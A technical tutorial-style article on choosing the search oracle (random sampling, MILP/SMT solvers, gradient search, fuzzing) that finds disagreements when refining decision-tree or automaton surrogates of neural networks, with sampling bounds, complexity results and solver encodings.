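# Choosing the counterexample oracle for refining surrogates of neural networks

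## The refinement loop and the job of its oracle

A surrogate is a simple, readable model that stands in for a trained neural network, called the target network. It might be a decision tree, which a loan officer can follow branch by branch, or a finite automaton, which moves from one state to the next as it reads each input symbol. People build surrogates because nobody can read the long chain of matrix arithmetic in the target network. But a surrogate is only useful if it behaves like the target network, and one fitted once to a batch of examples will usually disagree with it on some inputs.

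The standard way to repair a surrogate is a loop. A search procedure, the oracle, looks for an input on which the surrogate and the network disagree. The analyst refits the surrogate with that input included and runs the search again. The oracle can be random sampling, a constraint solver, gradient-based search or coverage-guided fuzzing, a technique from software testing. These procedures differ in how much computation they need, which disagreements they find, and how strongly a search that finds none suggests that the two models agree.

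### The disagreement set

Write f for the target network, g for the surrogate and X for the input domain, the set of inputs over which the two ought to agree. If both models output labels, the disagreement set is

{x in X : f(x) ≠ g(x)}

If they output numbers, the analyst picks a tolerance τ > 0 and the set becomes

{x in X : |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ τ}

Any member of the set is a disagreement, and a disagreement that the oracle returns to the loop is a counterexample.

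The choice of X deserves as much care as the choice of g. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) compares a model with a trusted reference model over a certification set, which should contain every input the model might conceivably receive, even one as improbable as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. A separate probability distribution D over X describes how often such inputs occur. The size of the disagreement set under D is the probability that one random draw from D lands in it. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) used the same quantity as the distance between two sets.

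### One turn of the loop

Take a made-up network that approves or refuses loans on the basis of two numbers, income and debt-to-income ratio.

1. Run the network on 1,000 applications and record its verdicts.
2. Fit a decision tree to those 1,000 labelled applications.
3. Start the oracle. Suppose it returns an applicant with an income of 30,000 and a debt ratio of 0.55, whom the tree approves and the network refuses.
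4. Run both models on that applicant to confirm the disagreement. The check costs almost nothing, and some oracles need it: *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) warns that incomplete verifiers often raise false alarms with spurious counterexamples.
5. Add the applicant, with the network's verdict, to the data. Refit the tree on all 1,001 applications and go back to step 3. The loop ends when the oracle finds nothing or the budget runs out.

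The label in step 5 comes from the network, even if the network is wrong about the applicant, because the surrogate is meant to imitate f, including its mistakes.

Step 5 has variants. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (2019), which builds fast surrogates for compute-intensive models of physical systems, follows the plain rule of combining the new data with the old and rebuilding the surrogate without changing its configuration. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (2023) starts from a network with some neurons deleted and responds to a counterexample by putting neurons back. A comparison of oracles needs to hold the refitting step fixed, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the oracle or the refitting improved the surrogate. The plain rule is the natural choice, though a tree of limited size may still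 misclassify the new applicant after refitting, since one point among 1,001 has little effect on the fit.

### Membership and equivalence queries

The loop's terms also come from Angluin's paper. In a membership query, the learning algorithm submits one input and gets back its label. In an equivalence query, it submits a hypothesis and gets back either "yes" or a counterexample. Her definition allows any counterexample to be returned, so a learning method counts as successful only if it works no matter which one it receives.

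When the teacher is a neural network, membership queries are trivial to answer and equivalence queries are very hard. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) extract automata from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. They answer a membership query by running the network on the string. They judge that answering an equivalence query exactly is likely to be intractable, so they approximate the answer. Every oracle in a refinement loop is, in this sense, an attempt to answer equivalence queries about a network.

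Angluin took the oracle as given. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, treat it as something the engineer designs and ask which of several valid counterexamples is best to return. Their view is more realistic for surrogates, because no oracle exists until someone picks one.

### Finding and stopping

The oracle must supply counterexamples that improve the surrogate, and it must also justify ending the loop. Jha and Seshia distinguish two kinds of query. In a counterexample query, the oracle returns a counterexample if it can find one, so an empty answer means only that it found none. In a correctness query, the oracle is guaranteed to return a counterexample whenever the hypothesis is wrong. An oracle that supports only counterexample queries can therefore be very good at improving the surrogate but cannot justify ending the loop.

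Weiss and colleagues built an oracle of that kind. It compares the proposed automaton with a coarse map of the network's internal states, and every counterexample it returns is genuine. But they acknowledge that the network may still differ from both when the automaton and map agree. In 36 of 54 extractions from networks trained on randomly generated languages, the final automaton recognized exactly the language the network had been trained on. Once, the oracle accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

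That last case is a false stop, where the loop ends because the oracle found no counterexample, although disagreements remain. A loop that runs out of budget is different because it ends without any claim of agreement. To guard against false stops, Weiss and colleagues gave their oracle one accepted and one rejected string to try against every hypothesis. Without these strings, the loop could end on an automaton with a single state.

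An oracle can also fail in the opposite way, with an excellent stopping rule but unhelpful counterexamples. A constraint solver can prove that no disagreement exists, but when one does exist, it returns whichever solution its internal heuristics reach first. The query doesn't require that input to be likely or to represent a large region of error. Such counterexamples can harm the surrogate. Weiss and colleagues found that long counterexamples often made the automaton grow very large without generalizing well, and they always returned the shortest one available.

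### Fidelity and maximum deviation

Which counterexamples are useful depends on the surrogate's purpose. One aim is to maximize fidelity, the share of inputs drawn from D on which f and g give the same label. The other is to minimize the maximum deviation, the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)| over all inputs in X, however improbable.

Fidelity can be high when the maximum deviation is large, and low when it is small. Suppose f and g output the probability that a loan is approved, and the cutoff for approval is 0.5. If they match except on a strip of inputs with probability 0.001 under D, where f outputs 0 and g outputs 1, fidelity is 99.9% but the maximum deviation is 1, the worst possible value. If instead f is 0.51 everywhere and g is 0.49 everywhere, the maximum deviation is only 0.02 but fidelity is zero.

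Real stand-ins show a similar gap between the typical and the worst case. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested circuits, small subsets of a language model's components that are meant to reproduce its behaviour on one narrow task. They measured the distance between the two output distributions by KL divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. For a task of completing a sentence with the right name, the mean over a million sampled input pairs was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64. The worst cases often involved romantic objects such as a kiss or a necklace, a slice of the inputs that an average can easily hide. Since the maximum comes from sampling, the true one may be higher still. (A mean of 5.15 is already poor, so this is evidence of a long tail rather than of a faithful circuit with one bad spot.)

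The same experiments show why the definition of disagreement matters. A circuit for a task about comparing years reached a divergence of 5.31 from the full model, yet both had the same most likely output in each of the circuit's ten worst cases. None of these cases is a disagreement if the oracle compares labels, though all ten could be if it uses a tolerance on the divergence.

Fidelity also depends on D. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), a study of copying tree-based models through queries, reports fidelity both on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space and on test data. The first measures how well the copy follows the decision boundary everywhere, and the second measures how well it mimics the original on realistic cases. Only a copy that never disagrees with the original is guaranteed a perfect score on both.

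Maximum deviation does not depend on D. Wei and colleagues chose this worst-case measure because harmful outputs often arise on inputs that the data did not cover, though they concede that it may be more conservative than necessary. It is also much harder to certify. They knew of no method for explaining an already trained model that guarantees a bound on the gap between model and explanation over the whole domain.

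### The four oracles

**Random sampling** draws inputs from D, or from another distribution over X, and compares the two models' labels. It needs only those labels, so it works even when the analyst can query the network but not inspect it. Angluin proposed sampling as a practical substitute for equivalence queries.

**Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) and mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solvers** take constraints that describe f, g and the condition that their outputs differ. Any solution is a counterexample, and showing that no solution exists proves that f and g agree over X. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) uses this reduction to compare two networks. The solver needs the network's full weights.

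**Gradient-based search** starts from an input and moves it step by step in a direction that widens the gap between the outputs. It needs the gradient of f with respect to its input, which usually requires the network's weights or software that can differentiate through them.

**Coverage-guided fuzzing** randomly mutates inputs and keeps the mutants that put the network into an internal state unlike those already recorded. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) adapted the method to neural networks. One use was to find inputs on which a network disagrees with a copy that stores its numbers at lower precision. The fuzzer has to read activations, the values inside the network during a run, but Odena and Goodfellow often got good results from just the final layer or the one before it.

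Five properties matter in choosing between them.

- **Access.** Labels are the least an oracle can work with. Activations, gradients and full weights each demand more cooperation from whoever owns the network.
- **Cost per call.** A call may be a thousand quick runs of the network or a solver query that hits its time limit. Jha and Seshia separate the cost of each oracle call, the cost of each refit and the number of turns, and an oracle with cheap calls can still lose if its counterexamples teach so little that the loop needs many more turns.
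- **Completeness.** A complete oracle, given enough time, finds a disagreement whenever X contains one.
- **Where in the disagreement set its finds lie.** The set may be one broad region, a scatter of slivers, or both. Random sampling hits each part in proportion to its probability under the sampling distribution, whereas the other oracles favour whatever their search rule happens to reach.
- **What "none found" means.** It can be a proof over X, a statistical statement about D, or merely a report that the search failed. In the loan example with the 0.001 strip, 1,000 independent draws from D would miss the strip about 37% of the time.

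Even a proof applies only within its stated domain and assumptions. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) checked a small circuit, built into a modified language model of GPT-2 size, against a short symbolic program that chooses the correct closing quotation mark. The two agreed on all 1,280 prompts in the declared domain. The proof covers only those prompts, and Somani kept a counterexample from outside them to show this limit. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while the deployed network uses rounded floating-point numbers.

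A verifier can also return "unknown". When Somani tested whether small internal perturbations could change a small model's decisions, the verifier returned "unknown" for one version of the model on both of its tasks. The proof method failed on 64 of the 128 inputs for each task, although no decision had changed. A refinement loop that treats "unknown" as "no counterexample found" risks stopping while counterexamples remain.

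### Why the form of the surrogate matters

The oracle searches for inputs where the surrogate and the network differ, so the search depends as much on the surrogate's structure as on the network's. In an ordinary decision tree, where each test looks at one feature, every leaf covers a box of inputs, defined by an interval for each numerical feature and a set of allowed values for each categorical one. The tree gives the same output for every input in the box.

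Wei and colleagues observed in 2022 that methods for verifying neural networks handled a single model, in effect comparing it with a constant, and they left the comparison of two models to future work. Each leaf of a tree supplies such a constant, which makes the solver's task easier. A tree with 20 leaves splits the search for disagreements into 20 problems, each involving only the network and confined to one box. However, the boxes may be large, and researchers had mostly evaluated those verifiers on small neighbourhoods around individual inputs.

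The tree's constant output hinders gradient search, because the tree's gradient is zero inside every leaf and undefined at the edges, where the output jumps. The search can follow the network's gradient within a box, but the tree's gradient doesn't show which neighbouring box holds a disagreement.

An automaton fits the assumptions of gradient methods even less well. It reads strings, and nothing lies halfway between an opening and a closing parenthesis, so there is no small step to take. The strings usually have no length limit, so X is infinite. However, a single counterexample can improve an automaton a great deal, whereas one new applicant may only shift the edge of one box in the loan tree. When Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses, each counterexample extended the automaton to one more level of nesting, a rule that covers infinitely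 many strings.

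## What theorems say about sampling, exact search and the choice of counterexample

Random sampling has the simplest theory of the four oracles. Its guarantee takes a few lines to derive, and the derivation shows exactly what we can conclude when sampling finds no counterexample.

### How many draws are enough

Suppose the surrogate g disagrees with the network f on more than a fraction ε of the inputs drawn from D. A single draw then misses the disagreement set with probability below 1 − ε. If the draws are independent, all n of them miss it with probability below

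(1 − ε)^n ≤ exp(−εn)

To push this below δ, the oracle needs (1/ε) ln(1/δ) draws. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05 that is 2,996.

This covers one query, but a refinement loop makes many, and each is another chance of a false stop. Angluin's solution is to spend δ in shrinking instalments: δ/2 on the first query, δ/4 on the second and δ/2^i on the i-th. The instalments never add up to more than δ, however long the loop runs. The i-th query then needs

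n(i) = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

draws. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, use this schedule to extract automata from language models. With the same ε and δ as before, the first query needs about 3,690 draws and the tenth about 9,930. Ten queries together need at most about 68,000 runs of the network, and usually far fewer, because a query ends as soon as it finds a disagreement.

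The formula does not depend on the number of input features, the size of the network or the type of surrogate. Increasing confidence by making δ a hundred times smaller adds only about 4,600 draws to each query, whereas making ε a hundred times smaller multiplies the number of draws by a hundred.

*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the first counterexample turns up only after n draws, the current hypothesis probably has an error of the order of 1/n. An analyst can therefore track the surrogate's progress without a separate test set.

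The guarantee requires fresh draws from a fixed distribution for each query, and both conditions are easy to break. If the analyst reuses one pool of 10,000 inputs, the surrogate will have been fitted to counterexamples from that pool, so its agreement with the network on the remaining inputs no longer supports the bound. The second condition fails when the inputs are whichever ones the learning algorithm happens to query. da Silva and Yovine ran into this problem. Their surrogates can accept only strings whose brackets match, so they logged every string with mismatched brackets that the learner tried and the network accepted. One such string proves that no surrogate of this type can match the network exactly. But da Silva and Yovine note that finding none puts no bound on how often the network accepts such strings, because the course of the learning determined which ones were tried.

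### What the bound leaves open

Disagreements rarer than ε can go undetected. If the disagreement set has probability 0.0001 under D, a first query of 3,690 draws misses it 69% of the time, and a tenth query of 9,930 draws misses it 37% of the time. The bound also does not limit the maximum deviation.

The bound also applies only to inputs drawn from D. If no input is more than c times as likely under another distribution Q as under D, the disagreement rate under Q is at most c times the rate under D. For example, if a recession makes some kinds of loan applicant 20 times as common, a surrogate that disagreed with the network on 0.1% of the old applicants could disagree on 2% of the new ones. If Q includes applicants who have zero probability under D, no finite c exists and the old sample gives no guarantee for Q.

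### Sampling for rare disagreements

Statisticians have several ways of reaching rare events with fewer draws. Each depends on some knowledge that plain sampling doesn't need.

**Stratified sampling** divides X into regions, called strata, and draws a chosen number of inputs from each. The analyst must be able to sample within each stratum and must know its probability under D to calculate the overall disagreement rate. Suppose the disagreements have probability 0.001 and all lie in a stratum of probability 0.01. The disagreement rate in that stratum is 10%, so 30 draws there find a disagreement about 96% of the time. Plain sampling needs about 3,000 draws for a similar chance. The saving comes entirely from knowing which stratum to search, since making 30 draws in each of 100 such strata also takes 3,000 draws.

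The leaves of a decision tree are natural strata. A leaf with probability 0.0002 receives on average less than one of the 3,690 draws in a plain first query. If the oracle divides the same budget equally among 20 leaves, each gets 184 draws, enough to detect a disagreement rate of 1.6% within any given leaf with 95% probability. Equal division suits a reader who will follow individual branches, but it gives the common leaves fewer draws, so the guarantee on overall fidelity can be weaker.

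**Importance sampling** draws from a different distribution, Q, that the analyst expects to produce more disagreements. Each disagreement then counts with weight w(x) = D(x)/Q(x), which corrects for the change of distribution:

estimated disagreement rate = (1/n) × (sum of w(x) over the disagreements found)

If Q gives the 0.001 strip from the loan example a probability of 0.1, each hit counts as 0.01, and 30 draws will probably include at least one hit. The estimate is right on average as long as Q can produce every disagreement that D can.

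A bad Q may look like a good one. Suppose a second strip also has probability 0.001 under D, but Q gives it only 0.00001. Then 3,000 draws from Q miss the second strip 97% of the time, so the estimate usually leaves it out, and the computed error bar doesn't reflect the omission. A simple safeguard is to choose between D and Q with a fair coin before each draw. A disagreement rate of ε under D is at least ε/2 under this mixture, so doubling the number of draws preserves the original guarantee. The first query then needs about 7,380 draws, which seems a small increase for protection against a poor choice of Q.

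**Multilevel splitting** approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. It needs a score that rises as inputs get closer to disagreement, such as |f(x) − g(x)|.

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from D and keep the 100 with the largest gaps.
2. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
3. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the gap below the level just reached. The steps must follow a rule that leaves D, restricted to inputs above that level, unchanged.
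4. Repeat until the gap reaches the tolerance τ.

The probability of a disagreement is roughly the product of the fractions kept at each level. Six levels that each keep one tenth can therefore reach events with a probability of one in a million. With 20 random steps per copy, the procedure needs about 101,000 runs of the network. Plain sampling would need about three million draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one disagreement.

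Splitting can't work from labels alone, because a score with only two values has no intermediate levels. It can also miss a disagreement region surrounded by good agreement, because the samples that survive the early levels will probably all lie elsewhere. A box-shaped leaf with the wrong output among correct leaves could be such a region. When splitting finds nothing, the reliability of that result depends on how thoroughly the random steps explored, which is hard to check. The proof for the coin-flip mixture doesn't depend on a guess about where the disagreements are.

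### The worst case for exact search

Exact search can rule out any disagreement on X, however improbable and under any distribution, but it is hard in the worst case. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) studied ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, they proved that deciding whether some input in X makes two such networks' outputs differ by at least τ is NP-complete, and that proving no such input exists is coNP-complete.

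NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here the proposed solution is an input, and the check is to run both networks on it. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance of one in time that grows only polynomially with its size. In a coNP-complete problem, the short proof exists for the answer "no" instead. A single input on which the networks differ refutes equivalence, but nobody knows of a proof of equivalence that is always short.

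Teuber and colleagues take a problem known to be NP-complete and turn it into a question about two networks. The problem is to decide whether any input to a single ReLU network N satisfies a given list of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs.

1. The first network is N itself.
2. The second network contains a copy of N and some extra units. For each constraint, written as "a ≤ b", the extra units compute max(0, a − b + τ). The result is at most τ exactly when the constraint holds.
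3. More ReLU units take the largest of these values, m. So m ≤ τ exactly when every constraint holds.
4. The second network computes d = max(0, 2τ − m) and adds d to the output of N.

The two outputs differ by d, which is at least τ exactly when m ≤ τ. For example, suppose τ = 1 and the only constraint is "output ≤ 3". If N outputs 2, then m = 0 and d = 2, so the networks disagree and the constraint holds. If N outputs 3.5, then m = 1.5 and d = 0.5, so the gap is below the tolerance and the constraint fails. An oracle that always found disagreements would therefore also solve the original problem. The extra units increase the network's size only polynomially.

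Using a readable surrogate doesn't avoid the worst-case difficulty of finding a disagreement. The output of N appears on both sides of the comparison, and removing it from both leaves a network that outputs d and a surrogate that outputs zero everywhere. That surrogate is a decision tree with a single leaf, yet finding a disagreement is as hard as before, because the difficulty comes from the network.

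Unless P = NP, no oracle, whatever its search method, can both finish in polynomial time on every pair of models and always find a disagreement when one exists. The sampling guarantee is consistent with this because it doesn't cover disagreements rarer than ε, and all the disagreements in a hard instance can lie in a region that sampling will almost never hit.

But the theorem can't be used to predict how long a solver will take on a particular trained network. It implies that for any given algorithm, some instances are hard (again unless P = NP), and the instances in the proof contain structures that training would be unlikely to produce. The theorem also can't be used to rank solvers, whose performance can differ widely. In 900 searches where a disagreement was known to exist, Teuber and colleagues' own tool found one within two minutes in 890 cases, while a MILP-based tool did so in 305.

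While the surrogate is still poor, the solver needs to find only one input where the surrogate and the network disagree, and it may find one early in its search. On the last iteration of the loop, it must prove that no such input exists anywhere in X. An analyst who extrapolates from the early iterations will therefore probably underestimate how long the last one takes.

### Smallest and bounded counterexamples

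When the surrogate and the network disagree on several inputs, the oracle has to choose which one to return. Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, asked whether a learner that always receives the smallest counterexample can learn things that a learner given arbitrary counterexamples can't. In their example, the learner has to find a rectangle on an integer grid with corners at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and first guesses that it contains every point. If the oracle always returns the wrongly included point nearest the origin, the counterexamples can be (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which together determine all four sides. An arbitrary counterexample such as (1000, 0) rules out far less. A leaf of a decision tree is also a box, so the smallest counterexamples might be better for trees too.

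The general result is less encouraging. In their model, the learner tries to identify an unknown set of natural numbers from an infinite family of candidates. The numbers stand for inputs in order of size, such as strings in order of length. The learner receives a stream of members of the target set, and the oracle returns numbers that the current guess wrongly includes. The learner succeeds if its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes. One type of oracle is more powerful than another if it lets learners succeed on more families.

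By this measure, always returning the smallest counterexample adds no power. A learner that receives any counterexample can find the smallest one itself by testing the smaller members of its guess one at a time, then continue as if the oracle had returned that one.

This argument ignores how many tests the learner needs. If c is a million, the learner may need a million extra tests, and in a surrogate loop each test is one run of the network. The trick is therefore practical for binary strings of length 19 or less, of which there are about a million, but not for strings of length 40. Jha and Seshia say explicitly that their results on infinite families concern whether the learner eventually succeeds, not how quickly, so the results don't conflict with the trouble that long counterexamples caused Weiss and colleagues.

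Limiting the size of counterexamples changes what a learner can achieve, and the effect depends on the learner's memory. The table compares each type of oracle with one that returns arbitrary counterexamples.

| Counterexample returned | Learner with finite memory | Learner with unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest one | Equal power | Equal power |
| One below a fixed bound | Weaker | Weaker |
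| One smaller than a positive example already seen | Neither is stronger | Weaker |

With a fixed bound, no counterexample can separate two candidate sets that differ only above the bound. For example, an oracle that tests an automaton only on strings of up to 20 symbols cannot detect errors that occur only on longer strings.

The history-bounded oracle, in the last row, fails on the family of sets {0, 1, ..., i}. Every number outside such a set is larger than every number inside it, so the oracle never has a counterexample it is allowed to return. Yet it can help a learner with finite memory. Such a learner may need examples it has already discarded, and it can recover them from the oracle's replies, which depend on the largest example so far. In the family that Jha and Seshia construct, the learner proposes numbers that are known to be wrong, such as 9, 27 and 81, and notes when the oracle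 stops returning counterexamples. This gives the learner a rough size for the largest example, and it can then test the possible members below that point one by one.

This trick doesn't help a learner that stores all its examples, as the loan loop does, so history-bounded search only restricts which counterexamples it can receive. Jha and Seshia compare such search to software testing that mutates a correct run to find bugs, and a fuzzer that stays close to its starting inputs has a similar limit. Their results give no reason to impose this limit on a loop that keeps its data, although it may still reduce the computation needed for the search.

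When the number of candidates is finite, eventual success is easy to guarantee, and the main question is how many counterexamples are needed. A lower limit is the teaching dimension, the number of labelled examples that a perfectly helpful teacher would need to single out the hardest target. Jha and Seshia proved that learning with the fewest queries is NP-hard. Each example rules out some of the wrong candidates, and choosing the fewest examples that together rule out all of them is the minimum set cover problem. Even an analyst with a complete list of disagreements would have no fast general method for choosing the best sequence, unless P = NP.

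### Random counterexamples

Choosing counterexamples at random can greatly reduce the number of queries a learner needs. Angluin and Dohrn (2017), in *The Power of Random Counterexamples*, studied learners that must choose every hypothesis from a finite class of N candidates. Some classes require a number of queries proportional to N if the oracle always returns the least helpful counterexample, but an expected log2 N queries are enough for any class if the oracle draws counterexamples at random from a distribution the learner knows.

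Braverman and colleagues illustrate the gap with N candidates that each label a different one of N points positive. When the learner proposes the wrong point, the hypothesis and the target differ only on the proposed point and the true one. An unhelpful oracle always returns the proposed point, which rules out a single candidate, so it can force N − 1 queries. An oracle that picks one of the two points at random returns the true one half the time, so the learner finishes after about three queries on average.

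This works in general because of a kind of majority vote. From the candidates consistent with every counterexample so far, the learner proposes the one that most often matches their majority on inputs drawn from D. The proposal and the target match the majority equally often where they agree, so where they disagree, the proposal must match it at least as often as the target does. Only one of them can match the majority on each such input, so the target matches it on at most half of the disagreements, weighted by D. A random disagreement therefore has at least an even chance of putting the target outside the majority, which eliminates at least half of the candidates. This simplified version of an argument by Braverman and colleagues gives at most about 2 log2 N rounds. Angluin and Dohrn's algorithm has the sharper bound, and Bhatia (2021) found another algorithm with a similar guarantee.

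The sampling oracle returns exactly this kind of counterexample, because the first disagreement among independent draws from D is a random draw from the disagreement set. Theorems therefore support both its counterexamples and its stopping rule.

Braverman and colleagues extend the result to every symmetric oracle, meaning one that picks the same counterexample if the hypothesis and the target swap places. An oracle that returns the first disagreement in a fixed order, such as shortest first, is symmetric. The expected number of queries is at most proportional to the Littlestone dimension of the class, which is the depth of the deepest tree of yes-or-no questions about labels in which every sequence of answers fits some candidate. The Littlestone dimension never exceeds log2 N and can be much smaller. For the one-positive-point class, it is 1 however large N is. Chase and Freitag (2019),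 in *Bounds in Query Learning*, had already proved a bound of this form for random counterexamples.

The other three oracles are unlikely to be symmetric. A solver's search path depends on how the two models are encoded, and the network guides both fuzzing and gradient search against a tree. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee that these oracles avoid the unhelpful sequences of counterexamples that make some classes slow to learn, though their counterexamples aren't necessarily worse.

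The choice of counterexample matters only because the surrogate has to be readable. If the learner could propose a majority vote over all remaining candidates, any counterexample would eliminate at least half of them, and the choice of oracle would hardly affect the number of queries. But a majority vote of a billion decision trees is not a single readable tree. Braverman and colleagues give the example of learning a ranking, where majority votes on each pair of items can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is not a ranking.

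### How close these learners come to real surrogates

The logarithm keeps the bound small even for huge classes. For example, a decision tree with three levels of tests and eight leaves has seven tests. If each test compares one of two features with one of 100 thresholds, and each leaf has one of two labels, there are at most 200^7 × 2^8 such trees, or about 3.3 × 10^18. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 61.5, so if the network computed the same function as one of these trees, Angluin and Dohrn's learner would identify it with at most 62 queries on average.

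No one could run that learner by scoring every candidate, though. Standard tree-fitting software builds a tree one test at a time and doesn't track which other trees are still possible. The refitted tree may even get the latest counterexample wrong, which the theorems don't allow.

A more basic problem is that the target has to belong to the class, and a trained network will almost never be an eight-leaf tree. After enough counterexamples, no candidate fits them all, so there are no candidates left to halve. Suppose the best tree of this size disagrees with the network on 3% of inputs. Whichever tree of that size the analyst fits, a sampling oracle with ε = 0.001 will find a disagreement after at most about 33 draws on average, and the loop will almost certainly run until the budget ends. The theorems don't address which counterexamples lead to the best imperfect tree.

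Infinite classes can also rule out any bound on the expected number of queries that holds for every target. Braverman and colleagues show this by again using the candidates with one positive point, but letting the point be any natural number and making large numbers increasingly improbable. If the true point is far enough out, random counterexamples will nearly always be the learner's own wrong guesses. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) proves a bound for countable classes of finite Littlestone dimension when the target is random as well. That result doesn't cover decision trees with real-valued thresholds. Even a single threshold between 0 and 1 gives infinite Littlestone dimension, because an oracle can keep halving the interval in which the threshold might lie. Rounding the thresholds to a grid makes the class finite, as in the example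 above.

Automaton learning is closer to the theory. Its standard algorithms keep every hypothesis consistent with the answers so far, and a network trained on a simple formal language may behave like a finite automaton. These algorithms also use membership queries, which the results on random counterexamples do not cover. For learning regular languages with membership and equivalence queries, Chase and Freitag derive a bound that, unlike those for earlier algorithms, does not depend on the length of the counterexamples. The harm that Weiss and colleagues saw from long counterexamples may therefore be partly due to the learning algorithm, and a different learner might tolerate an oracle that returns them. However, the bound assumes that a finite automaton can match the target exactly, which may not hold for a network that learned its language only approximately.

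## Solvers and the benchmarks on exact search for disagreements

Exact search is hard in the worst case, but solvers settle many practical comparisons within minutes. Solving time depends heavily on how the analyst encodes the comparison. Linear inequalities and binary variables are enough to encode a comparison between a decision tree and a ReLU network.

### Writing one leaf as a MILP

A MILP is a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose one leaf of the loan tree approves every applicant with an income between 20,000 and 40,000 and a debt ratio between 0.3 and 0.6. The network outputs a score s and approves if s ≥ 0. A disagreement in this leaf is an applicant within those ranges for whom s < 0.

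The box is already linear: 20,000 ≤ x₁ ≤ 40,000 and 0.3 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.6. A categorical feature needs one 0-or-1 variable per category. These variables must add up to 1, and the analyst sets them to 0 for categories outside the leaf.

The network alternates between weighted sums, which are linear, and ReLU units, which aren't. Let z be the weighted sum entering a unit and a = max(0, z) its output. If z stays between L and U everywhere in the box, with L < 0 < U, then four inequalities and one binary variable b describe the unit exactly:

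- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ U × b
- a ≤ z − L × (1 − b)

If b = 1, the last inequality becomes a ≤ z, so a = z because a ≥ z also holds. Since a can't be negative, this works only if z ≥ 0. If b = 0, then a ≤ 0, so a = 0, and a ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0.

The last step is to encode the disagreement. MILP solvers don't accept strict inequalities such as s < 0, so the analyst writes s ≤ −m for a small margin m > 0. If the solver finds no solution, there may still be applicants with scores between −m and 0. With more than two labels, the network disagrees with a leaf labelled c if some other label k scores at least m higher than c, and the analyst can solve one problem for each k. If the models output numbers, a leaf with the constant value v gives two problems, f(x) ≥ v + τ and f(x) ≤ v − τ.

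The tree sends an applicant with a debt ratio of exactly 0.6 to only one leaf, but the box in the MILP includes all of its edges. The solver may therefore return a point that belongs to the neighbouring leaf, where the tree and the network may agree. This matters in practice because solvers often return points on edges. Running the tree on the returned point shows whether it belongs to the neighbouring leaf.

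### Bounds and branching

The solver first relaxes the problem by letting each b take any value from 0 to 1. The result is an ordinary linear program, which is much faster to solve but allows outputs that the network can't produce. If L = −2 and U = 3, a unit with z = 0 can output as much as 1.2 in the relaxed problem, although the true output is 0. If L = −20 and U = 30, it can output as much as 12. These errors feed into the next layer, so tight bounds are important.

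The fastest way to compute L and U is interval arithmetic, which combines the smallest and largest possible values of the unit's inputs, but the intervals tend to become looser with each layer. The solver can get tighter bounds by maximizing and minimizing z subject to the constraints on all earlier layers, which requires solving two linear programs per unit. A unit needs no binary variable if L ≥ 0, because it then always outputs z, or if U ≤ 0, because it then always outputs 0.

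Branch and bound then searches for a disagreement:

1. Solve the relaxed problem. If it has no solution, neither does the original, so discard it.
2. If every b in the solution is 0 or 1, the solution is a disagreement. Stop.
3. Otherwise choose a fractional b and create two subproblems, one with b = 0 and one with b = 1. Return to step 1 for each.

If the solver discards every subproblem, the leaf contains no disagreement of at least the required margin. Thirty undecided units could produce about a billion combinations to check, though the solver usually discards large groups of them early.

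### One leaf at a time or the whole tree

The analyst can solve one problem per leaf or put the entire tree into a single MILP. The joint version gives each leaf a binary variable, requires exactly one of these variables to equal 1, and uses it to enforce that leaf's box constraints. Its weakness is that the bounds L and U must hold across the whole input domain. Separate problems cover smaller boxes, so they have tighter bounds and fewer undecided units, and they can run in parallel.

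Separate problems also let the analyst reuse proofs. A proof that the network approves everyone in a box doesn't involve the tree, so it is still valid after the analyst refits the tree. Any approving leaf of the new tree that lies inside the box needs no further search. This could save a lot of work late in the loop, when most leaves barely change.

A joint problem makes more sense for a surrogate that averages many trees. Such a surrogate is constant on each overlap of one leaf from each tree, and there may be too many of these overlaps to list.

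### The SMT version

In an SMT problem, the analyst can write each ReLU unit as a logical choice without any bounds:

(z ≥ 0 and a = z) or (z ≤ 0 and a = 0)

The tree becomes a set of nested if-then statements, and the condition s < 0 can stay strict. The solver picks one side of each "or" and checks whether the resulting linear constraints are consistent. If they aren't, it finds which choices conflict and adds a rule against that combination. For example, if no applicant in the box can activate both unit 3 and unit 8, the solver never tries that pair again. Several SMT solvers use exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors but is slow.

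Networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, need a different solver. dReal handles nonlinear functions over bounded domains and is "delta-complete". The analyst chooses a small δ > 0, and dReal returns either "unsat", which means that the constraints have no solution, or "δ-sat", which means that they have a solution once each is loosened by δ. If only the loosened constraints have a solution, dReal may return either answer.

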